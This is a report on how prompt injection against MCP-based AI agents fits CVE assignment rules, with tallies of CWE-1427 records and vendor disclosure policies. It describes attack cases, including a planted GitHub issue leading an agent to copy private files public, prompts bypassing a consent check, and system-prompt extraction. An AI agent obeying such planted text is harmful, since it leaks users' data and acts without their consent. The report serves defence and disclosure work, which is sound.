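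MCP servers are harder to keep up to date than Java libraries. A Java project lists its dependencies in a standard file that tools such as Dependabot can read. MCP applications have no equivalent, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). The most common name for the configuration file, mcp.json, appears in only 30.7% of the repositories that configure their servers in a file. Even if a scanner finds the file, it may not contain the version in use. Cyata's example configuration for mcp-server-git names the package and the folder the server may open, but doesn't include a version number.

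Remote servers are simpler for users because the operator installs the fix once for everyone. But if the operator has lost interest, users cannot install it themselves.

Three of the five fixes to the official TypeScript SDK in October 2026 protect a server only after its developer changes code or settings. KIberblick explains that the update for one flaw, which sends replies to the wrong client, stops an affected server from working until the developer rewrites it. This prevents the leak but gives developers a reason to delay the update. The rewrite also closes the leak on the old SDK version, so a scanner that compares version numbers could flag a server that is already safe from this flaw.

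The new check on access tokens requires the developer to change two parts of the program, and a server with only the first change rejects every request. Someone who sees this after an update may well switch the check off again, leaving the flaw open.

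## Prompt injection and the gap in CVE assignment

An AI agent with access to GitHub's MCP server can read bug reports and change repositories. If a stranger plants instructions in a bug report, the agent may follow them and copy private files into a public repository. PolicyLayer's list of MCP incidents gives no CVE identifier for this attack, and many other prompt injections have none either.

The harm is clear, but it is hard to say which product is flawed. The server read a report and wrote to a repository, as designed, and the user had permitted the agent to do both. The model treated a stranger's text as an instruction, but any language model can make that mistake.

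Prompt injection attacks do not fit well in a CVE record because they work only some of the time, there may be no version that fixes them, the product is often a hosted service, and the cause is spread across the model, client, server and permissions. None of these problems rules out a CVE identifier under the CVE Program's rules, but having the cause spread across components often makes one hard to get.

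### The four reasons and the rules

A model may obey a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Under the CVE definition, a weakness is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it, with no minimum success rate. CVSS scores can also reflect how difficult the attack is. In the task manager Vikunja, for example, anyone with write access to a project could put instructions into a coding agent's prompt through the project's title. The scorer marked this attack as complex and dependent on particular conditions, which helps explain its score of only 2.1. CIRCL, a security response centre in Luxembourg, lists the record on its index page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

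An injection that works only some of the time is harder to prove. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that issues in machine learning models have to meet thresholds of statistical validity, unlike flaws in traditional software. If an injection works one time in ten, a maintainer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it work. Confirming a fix takes more attempts, because even after 30 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level.

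Under rule 4.2.7, a vulnerability can receive a CVE ID even if it has no fix. The CVE record for LangAlpha, an AI agent that could run commands planted in web pages, lists every version up to 2026.09.07 as affected and no later version as safe.

Version numbers are less informative than usual. CVE-2025-36730 concerns the Windsurf code editor when it uses the SWE-1 model. The record's version field contains only the editor's version, 1.10.7, and the model appears only in the description, so a scanner that reads the version field can't detect which model someone uses. If the vendor retrains the model, the risk may change without a new version of the editor.

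Rule 4.2.3 also bars a CNA from refusing an identifier only because a product is hosted or uses AI. INCIBE, for example, assigned CVE-2026-4399 to a vulnerability in the chatbot Millie. Millie seems to be a hosted service, since the CVE description warns that attackers could use up the company's own OpenAI account.

It is hard to assign CVEs for prompt injection mainly because an attack can have more than one cause. Several parties could have prevented the GitHub attack. The model's developer could have trained it to resist planted instructions better. The client could have asked the user before writing anything to a public repository. The server could have refused to open private and public repositories in the same session, and the user could have given the agent access to only one repository. Each measure would have helped on its own.

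Weaknesses that suppliers can fix independently should get separate identifiers (4.2.11), so in theory this attack could produce three records, for the model, the client and the server. Each supplier can reply, however, that its product works as documented, and the user's choice of permissions isn't a product. The attack surely violates an implicit security policy, which makes it a vulnerability under the programme's definition, but a record has to identify a product. If every supplier declined, a Root would have to choose the product.

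Some injections do fail the rules:

| Situation | Rule | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks a chatbot into an answer that only that user sees | No security impact (4.1.2) | Normally none |
| A planted text gets past a general-purpose filter | Detection bypass (version 4.0) | Normally none for the filter, unless it claims to detect that pattern |
| The user has switched off approval for commands, as the manual allows | Documented change to the defaults (4.1.3.5) | Normally none |
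| A malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description (tool poisoning) | Deliberately malicious code (4.1.7) | None for the server |
| The agent is an in-house program that was never publicly available | Not publicly available (4.2.10) | Normally none |

The detection rule comes from the 2024 edition of the CVE Program's rules. It applies to guardrails, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. Bypassing a guardrail isn't usually a vulnerability in the guardrail, but the agent behind it may still have one. Similarly, a client that passes a malicious server's tool descriptions to the model without showing them to the user may have a flaw of its own.

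### CWE-1427

The weakness type for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the data from the developer's instructions.

"Neutralization" is a term from older kinds of injection. A developer can neutralise the input to a database query by sending the query and the values separately, so that the database never reads a value as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together as text, and according to the CWE entry it often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. The entry recommends marking untrusted input, training the model to disregard malicious text and monitoring its output. It also advises running each test several times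 and retesting whenever the model changes. These measures can make an injection less likely to succeed, but none separates data from commands as reliably as a database does.

CWE-1427 is a narrower type of CWE-77, so a tally such as Kjoelen's may include some prompt injections among its command injections.

According to the same entry, CWE-1427 may be the wrong label when the mistake was trusting a third party's text, as can happen with indirect prompt injection. In MCP, injected text usually arrives indirectly, through a web page, a file or a tool result. CNAs don't follow this advice consistently. The records for LangAlpha and for another agent, Vibe-Trading, have "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles and CWE-1427 as their only weakness type. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent, adds CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

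### The 29 records

In November 2026 CIRCL counted 29 CVE records with CWE-1427. Its index shows the ten with the highest CVE numbers, and a June copy of the page shows ten others, so anyone can check 20 of the records. At least ten of the 29 appeared between 25 August and 11 November 2026, so use of CWE-1427 is probably growing from a very small base.

Only one of the 20 records, CVE-2026-44717, mentions MCP. It concerns MCP Calculate Server, which lets a model do mathematics. Even if all nine of the others concerned MCP, the total would be ten.

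Agents are much more common. Eleven further records concern agents or tools built for them, and four concern Salesforce's coding tools, which probably contain agents too. In total, 12 to 16 of the 20 records involve agents. Of the remaining four, two are about chatbots and one is about an unspecified AI feature in GitLab that could leak a private issue.

The last record seems unrelated to language models. Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, used CWE-1427 for an installer flaw that lets an attacker hijack the order in which a program searches for files. That sounds like CWE-427, uncontrolled search path element, so someone probably typed an extra digit. As with the audio driver in the 24-record dataset, counting by one field includes a flaw of a different kind.

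Ten CNAs assigned the 20 records, and for half of the records the CNA also supplied the product. GitHub assigned three of them. It published nearly 7,900 records in the 180 days before the November copy, and an unknown number before that. None of the 20 covers a product from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Those companies may have such records under other weakness types, or among the nine that the two pages don't display, but the total of 29 clearly reflects how often the label was applied more than how many prompt injections there were.

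### What received the identifier

One explanation for the gap is that CVE identifiers go to the ordinary defect that let an injection cause harm, not to the injection itself. The cases below only partly support this. The table includes the GitHub case for comparison, and PolicyLayer's list is the only source for its lack of an identifier.

| Product | Identifier | What an attacker could exploit | Fixed version |
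|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Calculate Server | CVE-2026-44717 | The server ran its input as code | 0.1.1 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | CVE-2026-78379 | A prompt could bypass the request for human consent | 0.8.5 |
| LangAlpha | CVE-2026-109440 | The agent ran commands without approval | None listed |
| Eclipse Theia | CVE-2026-44688 | File and folder names could act as instructions | 1.71.0 |
| nnU-Net | CVE-2026-44246 | Any GitHub user could put text into an agent's prompt | 2.4.1 |
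| Windsurf | CVE-2025-36730 | A file name could act as an instruction | None listed |
| Millie | CVE-2026-4399 | Users could talk the chatbot out of its restrictions | 3.6.0, which is also the affected version |
| REMS | CVE-2026-126767 | Users could get the hidden system prompt | None listed |
| GitHub MCP server | None listed | A planted issue could make an agent copy private files | None listed |

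Six of the 20 records describe an ordinary software defect that a prompt can trigger. For example, MCP Calculate Server passed mathematical expressions to eval, a function that runs text as code. The title of its record includes "Prompt Injection", but anyone able to call the tool could have exploited the flaw without prompt injection.

The Strands case is less obvious. One of Amazon's tools runs Python code and is supposed to ask a person for consent first. An option turns off the consent request, and a separate tool for batching calls passed that option along. A crafted prompt could therefore get the model to run code without anyone's consent. Although the attacker's request goes through the model, the defect is in the consent check.

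Another six records describe flaws in how a program builds its prompt. Theia, a platform for making code editors, put file and folder names into the prompt without separating them from the system's instructions, so a hostile repository could steer the agent. The image-analysis project nnU-Net automatically passed each new GitHub issue to a Claude agent that could run commands, post comments and change labels, and its settings let any logged-in GitHub user trigger the agent. All six are prompt injections in the full sense, but each program has a specific flaw that its developer can fix, and five of the records list a fixed version.

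Two records, for Millie and REMS, describe a prompt injection and no other defect. Millie answered questions on topics outside its purpose, and REMS, a monitoring product, revealed its hidden instructions. INCIBE scored the Millie flaw 8.7 and rated its impact on confidentiality as high, although the description doesn't mention private data. It is doubtful whether either case has enough security impact to count as a vulnerability under CVE rule 4.1.2.

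The remaining six records can't be used to test the explanation, because five have too little detail, including all four from Salesforce, and the sixth is the mislabelled installer. In eight of the other 14, the identifier was assigned to the injection or to the way the program built the prompt, so the explanation is too narrow.

This sample underrepresents ordinary defects that an injected prompt can trigger, because it contains only records that someone labelled as prompt injection. It omits the flaws in the Figma, git and Markdownify servers, which an injected prompt can also reach, because their records are under other types. Ordinary defects would probably be the large majority in a sample of every flaw that an injection can trigger.

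A broader explanation that fits all 14 is that identifiers go to weaknesses that someone can locate in one named product. Windsurf has an identifier for each kind of weakness. CVE-2025-36730 is for adding a file name to the user's prompt, and CVE-2026-30615, from OX Security's research, is for letting the agent change its MCP configuration without first showing the user. The GitHub attack can't be located in one product because it depends on a combination of access that the user set up. A single case is weak evidence, but this kind of failure should be common in MCP because the model, client and server often come from different suppliers.

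A vulnerability can receive a CVE identifier even when it involves several suppliers. The nnU-Net attack involved GitHub's automation, Anthropic's agent and the project's own settings. The CVE record names nnU-Net, which had chosen who could start the agent. If a private company had made the same mistake in an unpublished repository, there would have been no public product to name.

Severity scores also depend on how much of the attack the scorer counts. Windsurf and Theia had almost the same flaw, with identical CVSS 4.0 ratings for how an attacker would exploit it. Tenable rated the Windsurf flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, which gave a score of 4.6. The Eclipse Foundation rated all three as high for Theia, which gave 8.4, presumably because Theia's other features could turn the injection into data theft or command execution.

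### How vendors treat reports

A supplier often gets the first chance to assign an identifier, so its attitude to AI flaws matters. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from nine of the research firm Gartner's AI-related product categories. They found 168 policy documents, while 96 companies (36%) had no way to report a vulnerability.

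Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The researchers divided the AI-related text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded 100 passages to test the method, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then counted how often policies included or excluded each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
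|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions. That is ten acceptances, which would be less than 4% of the 264 companies if each came from a different one. Most of the others don't mention prompt injection, so a researcher has to guess how they would treat a report.

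The table and the CVE records show a similar pattern. Companies readily accept a flaw if they can describe it as a breach of an ordinary security goal, whatever role the model played. One policy accepts reports only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. In 2023, four companies formally excluded categories such as extracting a model's prompt or getting off-topic answers from a chatbot. The REMS and Millie flaws fit these categories almost exactly, so whether such a flaw gets an identifier may depend mainly on whom the researcher asks.

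Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies exclude AI flaws in general. Some of the reasons have support in the CVE rules and others don't:

| Reason | Companies | Position under the CVE rules |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demonstrable impact | 8 | Valid if there is no security impact (4.1.2) |
| The model behaves as expected | 7 | Valid only if the behaviour doesn't violate a security policy |
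| Not consistently reproducible | 5 | The definition sets no minimum success rate |
| Low risk | 4 | Affects the severity score, not whether a flaw exists |
| No way to patch it | 2 | Not a reason to refuse (4.2.7) |

These policies mostly determine what a company will investigate or pay for, and a flaw outside a reward programme can still get a CVE identifier. In practice, though, a company that has closed a report as expected behaviour will probably not assign it an identifier. The sample consists of companies that Gartner tracks, so it may not represent the individuals who maintain many MCP servers.

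The figures may already be out of date. The researchers counted 205 AI-related changes to policies between December 2018 and August 2025, and at least 20 companies made changes in 2024. The CWE-1427 records are some evidence that vendors have continued to become more open. Amazon assigned two identifiers to flaws of this kind in August and October 2026. In October, GitLab published CVE-2026-96893, a flaw found by a GitLab employee that let one user's text enter an AI agent's instructions and cause commands attributed to other users. These cases show that some large vendors now publish such flaws, but they don't show how many reports those vendors reject.

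### The CVE Program's position

The security company Zafran reports in its article *No CVE No Problem* that the CVE Program formed a working group on AI in August 2024. According to later minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, the group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get identifiers.

By October 2025 the group had drafted a "playbook" for organisations that release products with AI features (CVE Board minutes, 2025). It covered prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files. The group thought that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and members asked for more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. That distinction is central to prompt injection, where the general weakness is the susceptibility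 of language models and the exploit is the planted text. The vulnerability, if there is one, is in a particular product that lets the text cause harm.

The programme's online forum in July 2026, "AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery", covered the large number of reports from people who use AI to look for flaws in all kinds of software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the notes (CVE Program, 2026), the meeting aimed to gather views, not to announce a policy. Prompt attacks appear in the notes only in a summary of survey comments, in a list of new risks from adopting AI, and the playbook doesn't appear at all.

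The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI laboratories assign identifiers to flaws that their AI systems find, for an initial six months. The pilot document is about other people's software, but it is also easy to misread, because one sentence speaks of focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications", which could suggest flaws in the laboratories' own products. A laboratory has to contact the supplier, check whether another CNA is responsible, and wait 72 hours before it assigns an identifier for a supplier that isn't a CNA.

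The pilot could affect prompt injection indirectly, if a laboratory's system finds an injection in someone else's agent. The laboratory would then need reproducible evidence and human validation, and it could not assign an identifier if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. These conditions are stricter than the general rules, and reproducible evidence would be hardest to produce for attacks that seldom succeed.

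Neither the forum notes nor the pilot tells a CNA what to do with the GitHub attack.

### More identifiers, or something else

The practical argument for more identifiers is that defenders need them to track flaws and act on them. A scanner can't warn about a flaw that has no record, and a company can't easily ask its suppliers about an attack that has no agreed name. Zafran argues that the lack of identifiers for AI problems delays fixes after the problems are discovered. Zafran has a commercial interest because it sells security products, but the missing alerts for Markdownify's second flaw show the same effect in ordinary software.

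A second argument is that the 2024 edition of the CVE Program's rules allows CNAs to recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. One example in the rules is software that sends data unencrypted, which was once normal and can now get a CVE. Developers currently accept that an agent may act on text from a stranger. If that comes to seem as careless as sending a password unencrypted, CNAs could start assigning CVEs for it without a rule change.

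NVIDIA makes the most developed case against, in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It asks two questions about any proposed CVE for a model:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA almost always answers no to both questions. A model that follows a hostile prompt is doing what it does with every prompt, and any other model might do the same. An identifier would only record that language models are open to an already known kind of attack. NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection attack, where the database works as designed and the flaw is in the application that sent it an unsafe query. It makes one exception, for a model deliberately given a back door through poisoned training data,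 because users can identify and replace that model file.

This argument is persuasive for models, but it doesn't justify leaving MCP injections without identifiers. If the fault lies in the application that gave the model too much freedom, the application should get the CVE. Vibe-Trading's agent, for example, ran the model's commands as root, the account with full control of the machine, without a list of permitted commands or an approval step. The developer could fix that whichever model was in use. The database comparison also has a limit, because no one can make a prompt safe as reliably as an application developer can make a database query safe.

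NVIDIA's second question is more useful for the GitHub attack. An identifier would help users if its record included a change they could make, such as limiting the agent to one repository. It would help much less if the record only listed the server as vulnerable to prompt injection, since nearly any server that returns text from strangers is vulnerable to it. If CNAs assigned an identifier to every such server, they would create thousands of records with the same advice.

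The volume of reports strengthens that objection. At the July forum, people who handle vulnerability reports complained of findings with no demonstrated security impact and of reports that ignored a product's trust model. It is very easy to produce a transcript of a chatbot saying something it shouldn't. If each transcript could lead to a CVE record, CNAs would spend even more time on flaws like Millie's and could take longer to get to injections that run commands.

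There are several alternatives to a CVE record for each injection:

- **Catalogues of attack types.** Zafran mentions the LLM Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, and ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attack techniques against AI. These can describe the GitHub attack as a type, but they won't tell a user which versions of which products to avoid.
- **Separate reporting channels.** Google has a dedicated channel for abuse risks, which it describes as often inherent to product features. Such a channel gives researchers somewhere to send a report, but the result need not become public.
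- **Worked examples.** The CVE Board supported a proposal to publish case studies of how CNAs assign identifiers. A case study of an attack across several MCP servers would be more useful than another definition.
- **Records of how flaws combine.** Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the July forum that CVE information should better capture the relationships between vulnerabilities in an attack. This would suit injections that exploit a weakness in one product to reach another.

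CVE records for injections that already qualify would also be more useful if the CNA stated in the description which model the researcher tested, how many attempts succeeded, and what permissions the agent had. Windsurf's record would then show whether the file name attack worked nearly every time or once in fifty attempts. The rules allow CNAs to include these details now, and Windsurf's record already names the model.
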